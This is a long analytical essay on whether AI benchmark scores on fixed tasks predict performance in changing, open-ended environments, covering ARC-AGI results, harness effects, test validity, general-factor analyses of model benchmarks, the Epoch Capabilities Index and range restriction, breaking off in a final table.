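# Do benchmark scores on fixed tasks predict competence in changing, open-ended environments?

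## Fixed tests, changing environments and what prediction means

In July 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of still picture puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from the same makers, is a set of small games whose rules and aim the player has to discover by playing. Sol's puzzle score was a poor guide to its game score. Newer models soon did better on the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% under standard conditions.

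Most public knowledge of what AI systems can do comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an agreed method of scoring. In a fixed-task benchmark, the tasks, goals and scoring rules are set before any system is tested, so results are easy to repeat and compare. People then use the same systems in offices, software projects and shops, where conditions change, other people act and nobody has fully specified the goal. Anyone who picks a system by its benchmark score is using its behaviour on the test to predict its behaviour at work.

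To play the ARC-AGI-3 games, a model has to work as an agent, taking a series of actions and observing the result of each. The software that passes in the inputs and supplies tools and memory is called the harness, and it can change scores a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the size of the change shows that a score reflects both the model and the harness. A forecast therefore has to account for the harness the system will use in practice.

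### How environments differ

An agent's environment is everything outside it that it can observe or affect. The widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) described several kinds of environment, and university courses still teach similar classifications. Slides from the University of Waterloo list six pairs of properties: fully or partially observable, deterministic or stochastic, static or dynamic, episodic or sequential, known or unknown, and single-agent or multi-agent.

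In an episodic environment, each task is independent, so a wrong answer to question 3 doesn't affect question 4, whereas in a sequential environment an early mistake affects the situations the agent faces later. An environment is fully observable if the agent's inputs show everything relevant to its next choice. Otherwise, the agent has to gather information and remember it. An environment is known if the agent knows its rules, meaning it can tell in advance what its actions will do.

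Course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, define a static environment as one that does not change while the agent is thinking. For comparing tests with workplaces, it is more useful to call an environment dynamic if its state changes during the task for any reason other than the agent's own actions. This broader definition covers changes such as a rival's price cut or an opponent's move in chess.

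The Waterloo list doesn't cover whether anyone has stated the goal. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, proposed three levels based on how much the instruction specifies. At the lowest level, the instruction identifies the specific problem and details what a solution should include. At the middle level, it gives only the type of problem. At the highest, it gives only a general domain, and the system must find the problems as well as solve them. In his clerical example, the low-level prompt identifies two rules in the job manual that may conflict, and instructs the system to ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. The high-level prompt only instructs the system to process the documents in its inbox according to the manual.

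Five familiar settings fall out roughly as follows.

| Setting | Sequence | What the agent can see | Outside changes | Rules | Other agents | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written exam | Separate questions | The whole question | None | Known | None | Stated |
| Coding benchmark | Many linked steps | Files it opens, usually not the grading tests | Few | Mostly known | Usually none | Stated |
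| Video game such as Pokémon Red | Thousands of linked steps | The current screen | Few | Fixed, but partly learned in play | Scripted characters | Set by the game |
| Shop | No natural end | Its own stock and sales | Demand, supply, prices | Partly unknown | Customers, suppliers, rivals | Profit, with many limits unstated |
| Research project | Months of linked steps | Scattered evidence | Other groups' findings | Often the object of study | Colleagues, reviewers, rivals | Partly chosen on the way |

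Small details can move a task from one cell to another. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats a benchmark with a reworded description or one extra permitted action as a different environment, even if the underlying task is the same. It also points out that programs in Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, can keep running between the agent's actions, so the environment can change on its own even in a coding benchmark.

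"Dynamic" and "open-ended" are separate properties, though writers on AI often treat them as one. An environment is open-ended when nobody has fully specified the goal, the relevant facts or the possible events in advance. The strategy game WarCraft III is dynamic because the battle continues while the player thinks, but its units, rules and victory condition are fixed. A historian working in a closed archive has an open-ended task that isn't dynamic, because the documents never change but nobody can list beforehand which of them matter or what would count as a good finding. A shop is both dynamic and open-ended. The ARC-AGI-3 games are interactive but not open-ended, and ARC Prize describes their mechanics and goals as deterministic and closed-ended. Success at a fast game is therefore evidence that a system can cope with change, but rather weak evidence that it can cope with an unstated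 goal.

### From question-and-answer tests to open-world evaluations

Methods of evaluation have spread out along a similar range. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, arrange them in a gradient of five levels:

1. Question-and-answer benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA, which are cheap to grade because the questions are often multiple-choice.
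2. Open-ended chat benchmarks such as WildBench, where the model writes a free reply but the exchange is short.
3. Agent benchmarks that record only the outcome. In SWE-bench an agent repairs real software and passes if the repaired code passes a set of tests.
4. Agent benchmarks whose evaluators also read the logs, to see how the agent succeeded or failed and whether it exploited a flaw in the grading.
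5. Open-world evaluations, which are long tasks in real settings, such as getting an app through Apple's review, that no program can neatly grade.

The gradient does not line up exactly with the properties in the table. The agent's environment is the same at the third and fourth levels, which differ only in how closely people examine what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues count a run of Pokémon Red as an open-world evaluation because it was a single long task that people judged by close observation, even though the game ran in a closed software environment. They acknowledge that the boundaries are blurry. A fifth-level result is therefore not necessarily about a dynamic or open-ended environment, and one has to check which properties the task had.

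Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations cannot be used to compare the accuracy of different models, because evaluators run each task only once or a few times and chance variation between runs may exceed the difference between the agents. Simpler tests can underestimate an agent's competence as well as overestimate it. An agent that fails a web benchmark because it met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, may have been able to do the task itself.

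### Order, level and rate

Suppose three models, A, B and C, score 90, 80 and 70 on a fixed test, and complete 30, 20 and 10 jobs out of a hundred in the field. Whether the test predicts field performance depends on which of three predictions we mean.

In the example, the test predicts the models' order in the field perfectly, from best to worst. The usual measure of this is rank correlation, which runs from -1 (exactly reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). The most common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)) for n models without ties, where D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Here every difference is zero, so the correlation is 1. If A and B changed places in the field, D would be 2 and the correlation would fall to 0.5. One swap between neighbours has such a large effect because there are only three models, which is a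 reason for caution about rank correlations computed over a handful of systems.

The same test is useless for predicting level if its scores are taken at face value. A manager who took 90% to mean that model A would finish nine jobs in ten would find that it finished only three. The gap is 60 points for every model, so a manager who knew about it could subtract 60 from each score. That correction cannot hold in general, because a model that scored 50% on the test would have a predicted success rate of minus 10%. A rank correlation of 1 does not reveal these problems, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not on the distances between them.

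The remaining prediction is about how fast performance improves. If C, B and A are successive models from one developer, released a year apart, then test scores and field results both rise by ten points a year, and the test predicts the rate correctly. If the field results had been 10, 12 and 14, the test would still rank the models correctly, but field results would improve only a fifth as fast as test scores. The comparison also depends on whether improvement is measured in points or proportionally. In the original figures, the test score rises by less than a third over the two years, while field success triples. Even when both rise by the same number of points a year, field results lag behind test scores. If the ten points a year continued, the field result would reach 70% six years after the test score did.

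Different people need different predictions. A buyer choosing between two products needs the order, so a test that gets the level wrong can still be useful. Someone deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds without supervision needs the level. A government planning for the next five years needs the rate and the lag.

### What a test measures and what it forecasts

Psychologists have long distinguished two kinds of test validity, and both apply to tests of machines. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. An arithmetic exam written in difficult English has poor construct validity for pupils who read badly. Predictive validity is the degree to which the score forecasts some later or outside result, such as marks at university. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) say an intelligence test should have both.

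A test can predict performance well without measuring what its name suggests. A vocabulary quiz might predict which clerks will keep the best accounts because more schooling helps with both. But if someone drills the clerks on the word list, their scores will rise without their accounts improving, and the quiz will stop predicting how well they keep accounts. A test with poor construct validity may therefore lose its predictive validity, especially when people have a reason to raise the score.

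Similar doubts apply even to tests designed to prevent drilling. *PotARCin* (2026) revisits ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the ARC puzzle sets, on which recent models score close to the maximum. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation and must apply it to a new grid. The paper examines whether a model that produces the right grid has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related applications, or can only produce that one output.

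### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

The theoretical form of the problem predates language models. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this precise, they used the framework of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to repeat behaviour that earns a numerical reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment and responds with an action. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

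One of their examples is a game with two coins. Before each toss, the player guesses whether it will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1, which wins half the time. If the coins are swapped for a pair that each land heads nine times in ten, a player who keeps guessing 1 wins only 18% of tosses, while one who notices the bias and switches to 2 wins 81%. A test that used only fair coins would give these two players nearly the same score.

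Legg and Hutter's full measure adds up the agent's performance over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, capped at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. No one can run this test, because the sum is infinite and K is not computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuited to evaluating real agents directly. The weights also depend on simplicity, not on which environments people care about. But the definition does make clear that a benchmark is a small sample from a very large space of environments. In Legg and Hutter's example, if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov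 would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

They also noticed that ordinary intelligence tests are static in their own way, because they measure what a person knows and can solve now, and the capacity to learn has to be inferred from that. The inference is unfair to people with little schooling, whose knowledge understates their capacity to learn. With machines, it tends to overstate that capacity. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. When a person plays chess well, we may infer a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player had to use that ability to learn it, whereas a chess program's skill may come from its programmers' intelligence.

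Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new situations differed from the old. If two systems both win 80% of games at a new board game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten thousand, a fixed test of skill would score them the same. But if the rules changed every hundred games, only the first could relearn the game before the next change.

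He wrote that task scores are an adequate measure if the system only needs to handle the task as originally specified, but that they fall short when it has to adapt to changes its makers did not plan for. His argument is chiefly about construct validity, and it leaves open how well scores on familiar tasks predict results on unfamiliar ones. Developers who build skill across thousands of tasks may get a system that copes with many related tasks, however inefficiently it learned. His own remedy is also open to the objection he raised. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle risks measuring aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

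## Why scores on different tests rise and fall together

A fixed test can help someone choose a system for unfamiliar work if systems that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on others. A model's physics results would then partly predict how well it does bookkeeping. Psychologists found this pattern in people more than a century ago, and it is still the best reason to expect a benchmark score to predict performance on other tasks.

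### Ability tests, jobs and a simulated town

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. To explain this, he proposed a single underlying variable, general intelligence or *g*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) summarises later research and gives an average correlation between ability tests of 0.45 to 0.50. The largest statistical factor, which psychologists call the general factor, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores.

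Researchers still disagree about what causes the general factor, *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary, which many studies have replicated, from *g* as a single cause inside the head. The same correlations could arise if every test drew on many small abilities and any two tests shared some of them. The correlations are enough for forecasting, whatever their cause, provided they also hold in new cases.

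General mental ability predicts job performance, though researchers dispute how strongly. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the correlation at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, put it at 0.31. Most of the difference comes from how they corrected for a limited range of test scores. Employers can measure the performance only of people they hired, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants, and this lowers the correlation. Schmidt and Hunter adjusted it upwards to compensate. Sackett and colleagues argued that the adjustment was too large, especially for studies that tested people already in their jobs.

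If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means that the higher scorer of two random applicants will be the better worker about 67% of the time. With a correlation of 0.31, this falls to about 60%. Even the lower correlation is useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, but neither is high enough to predict one person's performance with much confidence.

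Much paid work is routine, so job performance only partly shows how people cope with change. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues described a closer parallel in 1983. They asked 48 participants to act as mayor of Lohhausen, a small computer-simulated town, for ten simulated years. The participants had only a vague instruction to look after the town's well-being, and the simulation linked roughly 2,000 variables, so the task was both open-ended and dynamic. Intelligence test scores hardly predicted who would govern well.

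Later researchers suspected that the measurement was at fault, because one long run gives a single noisy result per person, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero. In *Complex Problem Solving and Intelligence*, Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015) combined 47 studies of how people manage simulated systems and found an average correlation with intelligence of 0.43. The correlation was highest for newer tests that give each person several small systems to control. Those tests are more reliable, but they are also tidier and more like ordinary intelligence tests, which may explain part of the higher correlation. Even so, 0.43 is almost as high as the usual correlation between two ordinary ability tests. In people, the ability to manage a changing system seems to correlate with the abilities that exams measure, at least when the system is small.

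### Factor analysis on a small table

Factor analysis is the method behind the claim that one general factor accounts for much of the variation. Suppose five models take three tests, with these percentage scores:

| Model | Law | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Q | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| R | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| S | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| T | 70 | 70 | 70 |

We first put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average, here 50, and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance of 1, for a total of 3. We then correlate each pair. In units of ten points, the deviations from 50 are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 for law and −2, 0, 1, −1, 2 for maths. Multiplying them row by row and adding the products gives 7. Identical columns would give 10, so the correlation is 0.7. The other two pairs also have a correlation of 0.7.

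We then look for the weighted sum of the three test scores that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Since all the correlations are equal, the best weights are equal, and the variance of the weighted sum is 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4. That is 80% of the three tests' total variance of 3. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component and its variance an eigenvalue.

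Factor analysis in the strict sense goes one step further and separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each:

score on a test = loading × factor + remainder

The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. For the correlations to be 0.7, each loading has to be √0.7, or about 0.84, so the factor accounts for 70% of the variance on each test. One factor explains everything these tests have in common, but a larger table may need several. Parallel analysis is a standard way to choose the number. It generates random tables of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in nearly all of them.

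The rows add up to 90 for P, 150 for each of Q, R and S, and 210 for T. The general factor rates Q, R and S equally, although their scores on each test span 20 points. A buyer choosing among these three for coding should compare their scores in the coding column.

### The general factor in language models

Language models show the same pattern more strongly than people do. Ilić and Gignac collected scores for 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) covers 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice reasoning problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes an analysis of 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most relevant to competence at work because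 a third of its benchmarks imitate paid jobs or long tasks with tools.

| Source | Sample | Mean correlation between tests | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human studies, as summarised by Ilić and Gignac | People | 0.45 to 0.50 | 40 to 50% of all variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 0.73 | 66% of all variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | 0.64 (ranks) | 72% of shared variation |
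| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 tests | Not given | 75% of all variation |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 tests | 0.79 (ranks) | 74.5% of shared variation |

Part of the gap between models and people comes from how they are tested. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain little noise. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the mean correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Their tests also covered less than a human battery does, with no spatial tasks or tests of short-term memory. Three composites of general-knowledge questions correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are nearly the same test. But in people, even the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard intelligence test, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its own 75% as a defect of current testing,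 since many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

Zhu's data come from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model under the same harness. The 6 July 2026 snapshot holds 548 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning or effort setting. Zhu kept the 421 that had scores on at least eight benchmarks. Four of the twelve benchmarks count as "economic": GDPval, which uses tasks from professional occupations; Terminal-Bench; and two tests, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The other eight cover science questions, research coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results rest on the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

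Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, compared with 1.79 at the 95th percentile of random tables. The second was 0.91, below its random threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis retained a single factor. A one-factor model assigns all shared variation to that factor by construction, so Zhu used a three-factor model to calculate the general factor's share. The result was 74.5%, above the 50% threshold Zhu had set before the analysis.

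Zhu had also predicted that the four economic benchmarks would form their own factor, but this prediction failed. All four load mainly on the same factor in the three-factor model, but parallel analysis doesn't support extracting three factors, and the factors are strongly correlated. On this evidence, the benchmarks that imitate paid work don't measure a clearly separate ability. A model that is better at graduate science questions will usually be better at these tasks too.

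### Predicting a benchmark that was left out

Predicting a hidden benchmark's scores from the other benchmarks is a harder test than finding correlations among known scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) fitted a small number of underlying capabilities to the benchmark scores of about 100 public models. It reported that scores on simpler tests, in which the model took no actions, precisely predicted how models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents. This was early evidence that scores on answering questions could predict scores on taking actions. However, the models studied predate the reasoning models that arrived from September 2024, and the agent results were also benchmark scores.

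Zhu repeated the exercise with current systems. For each economic benchmark, Zhu trained a statistical model on four-fifths of the configurations and predicted the scores of the remaining fifth from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. Release timing and model scale alone accounted for 46%. Using three factors instead of the average raised the share to 81% and cut the error to 0.43.

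A profile of several abilities predicts slightly better than one overall score, reducing mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear on GDPval, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. This is compatible with the structural test finding only one factor, because with only 96 cases a factor has to be fairly large to pass parallel analysis, while a small one can still improve a prediction.

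The advantage held for both linear methods that Zhu tried but reversed for both methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse. The average score is also a strong predictor partly because Zhu hid only one benchmark at a time, which made the trial easier. The predictors of GDPval, for example, still included Terminal-Bench and the two customer-service tests. Zhu did not hide all four economic benchmarks at once, which would have tested whether academic questions alone predict work-like tasks.

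### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a single number can summarise a model fairly well. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares it to an IQ test. The index also helps compare models from different periods, which were often not tested on any of the same benchmarks because old benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

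Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty would score 88% and a model one unit below it 12%. The curve flattens near 0% and 100%, so large differences in capability there produce small differences in score.

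The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fitting procedure adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark make it possible to place the two on the same scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index requires at least four benchmark results per model. By June 2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

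An index value has no meaning on its own, and a model with a given value can score very differently on different tests. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an index value of 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of AIME, a school mathematics competition, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

Ho and colleagues also compared capability with results from METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled human would need. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, while the median individual benchmark, among those with enough data, accounted for 62%. Combining many tests therefore predicts METR's results better than a typical single test does, probably because the peculiarities of each test partly cancel out. However, METR's measure is also a fixed-task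 benchmark. Capability and task length also both rise from one generation of models to the next, so a strong relation across generations doesn't guarantee a strong one between models of the same age.

Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully describe a model. In their data, several Claude models did better on the software benchmark SWE-bench than their capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds the index with separate axes for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and older question-and-answer tests. By its estimates, models have passed every human group on the scientific axis, while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence, a difference that a single index would average out.

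### How much is shared progress?

Suppose model P in the small table came out in 2023, models Q, R and S in 2025, and model T in 2026. Each pair of tests correlates at 0.7 across all five models, but at −0.5 among the three from 2025. The positive correlation comes entirely from including P, which is old and weak, and T, which is new and strong, so anyone who used it to choose between Q, R and S would do worse than by guessing.

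Krakauer finds this problem in real benchmarks. Early models do badly on everything and later ones do well on everything, so mixing them inflates the correlations. Scores can also rise together because models learn from overlapping collections of text and developers work to raise scores on known tests. When Krakauer analysed models from separate periods on four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the following six months and 64% from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. This decline could mean that models have become more specialised, but the last period contains only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

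Kearns looked at size instead of date. For each task, he predicted a model's score from its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and analysed the differences between the actual and predicted scores. This lowered the mean rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. He concludes that the general factor in earlier studies is best explained as a stand-in for size, and that the apparent general ability is an illusion.

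His figures support a weaker conclusion. After removing the effect of size, a correlation of 0.48 remains, which is about what psychologists find between human ability tests. Size accounts for slightly under half of the variation in his dominant factor. The largest factor's share dropped from 72% to 41% when he included size in his statistical model and allowed for the floor and ceiling of test scores. It dropped to the same 41% when he allowed for the floor and ceiling but left size out, so the drop is little evidence about the effect of size. His model predicted hidden tasks with a lower average error than a rival method, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

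For the commercial systems in Zhu's study, developers mostly keep the number of parameters secret, so Zhu used release date. Date accounted for about half the variation in general-factor scores. After Zhu removed the part of each benchmark score that a straight-line trend over time would predict, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points and recorded the actual 14.9 as a failure. (The threshold came from misreading Kearns's fall to 41% as the effect of size, which Zhu acknowledges.)

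The uncertainty around the estimate matters more than its narrow miss of an arbitrary threshold. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so shared progress could explain almost none of the first factor's dominance or a large part of it. When each underlying model had one entry instead of one per setting, the first factor's share fell by 24.1 points, from 90.2% to about 66%. On either estimate, one factor accounts for more than half of the shared variation among models after adjustment for date.

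Defenders of benchmarks can also question whether scores should be adjusted for release date and model size at all. Newer models are better partly because their makers improved the data, training methods and scale, and those improvements raise many abilities together. If the same changes raise both law and coding scores, then law scores do predict coding scores. This is a good argument for someone comparing a new model with one from two years ago. It is less useful to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month, because only the differences that remain after adjustment matter for that choice. Zhu therefore recommends comparing models within one release window.

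A stable ranking of models also doesn't guarantee a correct rate of progress. Zhu cites a separate price index for AI services that uses benchmark scores to measure quality. Removing benchmarks suspected of contamination (test material leaking into training data) barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

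### The bar exam

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, accept that a law graduate who passes the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, but they reject the same inference for AI models. They argue that a pass shows a model can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, but does not show whether it can counsel a nervous client or use judgement in an ambiguous case. In their view, the exam measures only an AI system's performance on the exam. They make the same argument about Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and tell readers who work in customer service or project management that it gives almost no guidance on which model would serve them best.

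This goes too far as a claim about which model is better. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, one of Zhu's twelve benchmarks, correlate positively with scores on the other eleven, including the two with simulated customers. The exam's questions have little in common with a banking dispute, but models that answer more of them correctly also tend to resolve more disputes.

Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly remember a conversation from last week, although no question tests it, because nearly everyone who can learn the law can also do that. We cannot infer the same about a model that passes, because abilities that occur together in people need not occur together in a machine. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues adapted human test batteries to measure ten broad abilities in AI systems, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the level of a well-educated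 adult. The results were very uneven, with high scores in areas that depend on knowledge and severe deficits in storing long-term memories.

We can't detect a gap of this kind from the general factor. If we took 25 points off every coding score in the small table, all the correlations would stay at 0.7, because the first step of the analysis subtracts each test's average. If every model scored zero on some ability, that ability would have no variance and would drop out of the analysis. A strong general factor among models is evidence that a model that is better at law is probably also better at programming, but it doesn't show that a model that passes the bar exam can do whatever else a human lawyer can do. It therefore supports predictions about how models rank much more strongly than predictions about how well they will perform.

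Defenders can answer that this is a reason to develop new norms rather than abandon the tests. Employers know what passing the bar exam implies because they have watched many lawyers at work. People could learn the same about models by recording what systems at each index value manage to do, and Epoch AI already converts index values into expected scores on particular benchmarks. But such norms cover only abilities that someone has measured, and a new training method could change which abilities are correlated.

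Research on people also compares test scores with results from outside the test battery, such as supervisors' ratings or sales figures. These studies of models compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) groups the inputs to Epoch's index into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, and all of them have scoring methods fixed in advance. Part of the general factor might therefore be skill at tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. Developers may also tune models to particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its index then overestimates those models. It sees some evidence that this happens more with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

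The variety of the benchmarks is the best reply to this worry. Skill at exam questions alone could hardly explain why the same models lead in physics problems, command-line work and simulated banking. The correlations have stayed high as test makers have moved away from the exam format, which is some reason to expect them to hold on tests slightly less like exams than the current ones. But there are already signs that the correlations vary. When Zhu grouped the benchmarks by how closely their scores agreed, ten of the twelve fell into one block. The other two were IFBench, which tests instruction following, and τ²-Bench, one of the two benchmarks with a simulated customer.

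## How well one set of results predicts another

The strong correlations between benchmarks come from large collections of models that vary widely in ability. Studies of smaller groups often find much weaker correlations, and sometimes none. Some of these studies try to predict something harder, such as how an agent will act based on how well a model answers questions. Others compare systems so similar that ranking them would be difficult even with a good test.

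### From reading tests to agent tasks

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' scores on long-document tests mostly correlate only weakly with their performance as agents, although an agent also has to keep track of a growing record of its own actions and their results. The study covered ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared their scores on LongBench v2, HELMET and MRCR, in which a model reads a long text and answers questions about it, with their results on 496 tasks in web search, coding, tool use and reasoning over long documents. The exception was a moderate correlation between results on the reasoning tasks and MRCR, which tests whether a model can track repeated references across a long text.

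Their method makes these correlations hard to interpret because it ignores which model in each pair was better. For each of the 45 pairs of models, they took the absolute difference in reading scores and the absolute difference in agent scores, then correlated the two sets of differences. If model A beats model B by 30 points at reading and loses by 30 points as an agent, the pair counts as agreement.

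The moderate correlation with MRCR shows the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have nearly the same MRCR score (80.0 and 79.1), but Gemini has the lowest reasoning score of the ten models (24.0) and GPT-5 has the highest (64.0). Both differ a lot from most other models on both tests, which raises the correlation between differences. Calculated from the published scores, that correlation is about 0.39, while the ordinary correlation between the scores is about 0.18.

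In the published averages for the ten models, the rank correlation between the three reading tests and the four kinds of agent task is 0.37. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.8, which is too wide to show whether reading scores predict agent performance well or not at all.

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, compared published scores for about a dozen models on exams of general knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems with the same models' scores on four agent benchmarks covering software repair, command-line work and customer service. The correlations were weak and mostly negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on the knowledge test MMLU differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the software-repair benchmark.

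The two sets of scores came from different versions of each model, which complicates the comparison. The exam scores came from base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions, while the agent scores came from the finished versions. Developers differ in how much of that further training they devote to agent tasks, and the base models' exam scores can't reflect this difference.

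Qin and colleagues also found evidence that static questions can predict agent performance if they have the right content. They turned records of successful agent runs into multiple-choice and text-completion questions. In one kind of question, the model sees the first steps of a software repair and chooses the best next step. Base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly with their finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the questions used material from SWE-bench itself, which may have strengthened the correlation. But scores on questions about web research also correlated strongly with scores on software repair, so shared material can't be the whole explanation. The sample was small because many developers don't release their base models.

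### Range restriction

The MMLU result also illustrates what statisticians call range restriction. A correlation is lower when the models in the sample differ less, even if the test works just as well. The same effect lowers the correlation between test scores and job performance among people already hired.

Suppose a test has a correlation of *r* with agent performance across all models. We can split the variation in agent performance into a part that the test score predicts, which is r² of the total, and a remainder of 1 − r². Now keep only a group of models whose test scores have *k* times the original standard deviation. The predictable part shrinks to k²r², but the remainder stays the same size. The correlation within the group is therefore

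r_k = k·r / √(k²r² + 1 − r²)

The average rank correlation between benchmarks in Zhu's study, 0.79, can serve as an example, although strictly speaking the formula applies only to ordinary correlations. The last column is calculated for scores that follow a bell curve.

| Spread of test scores in the group | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.79 | 79% |
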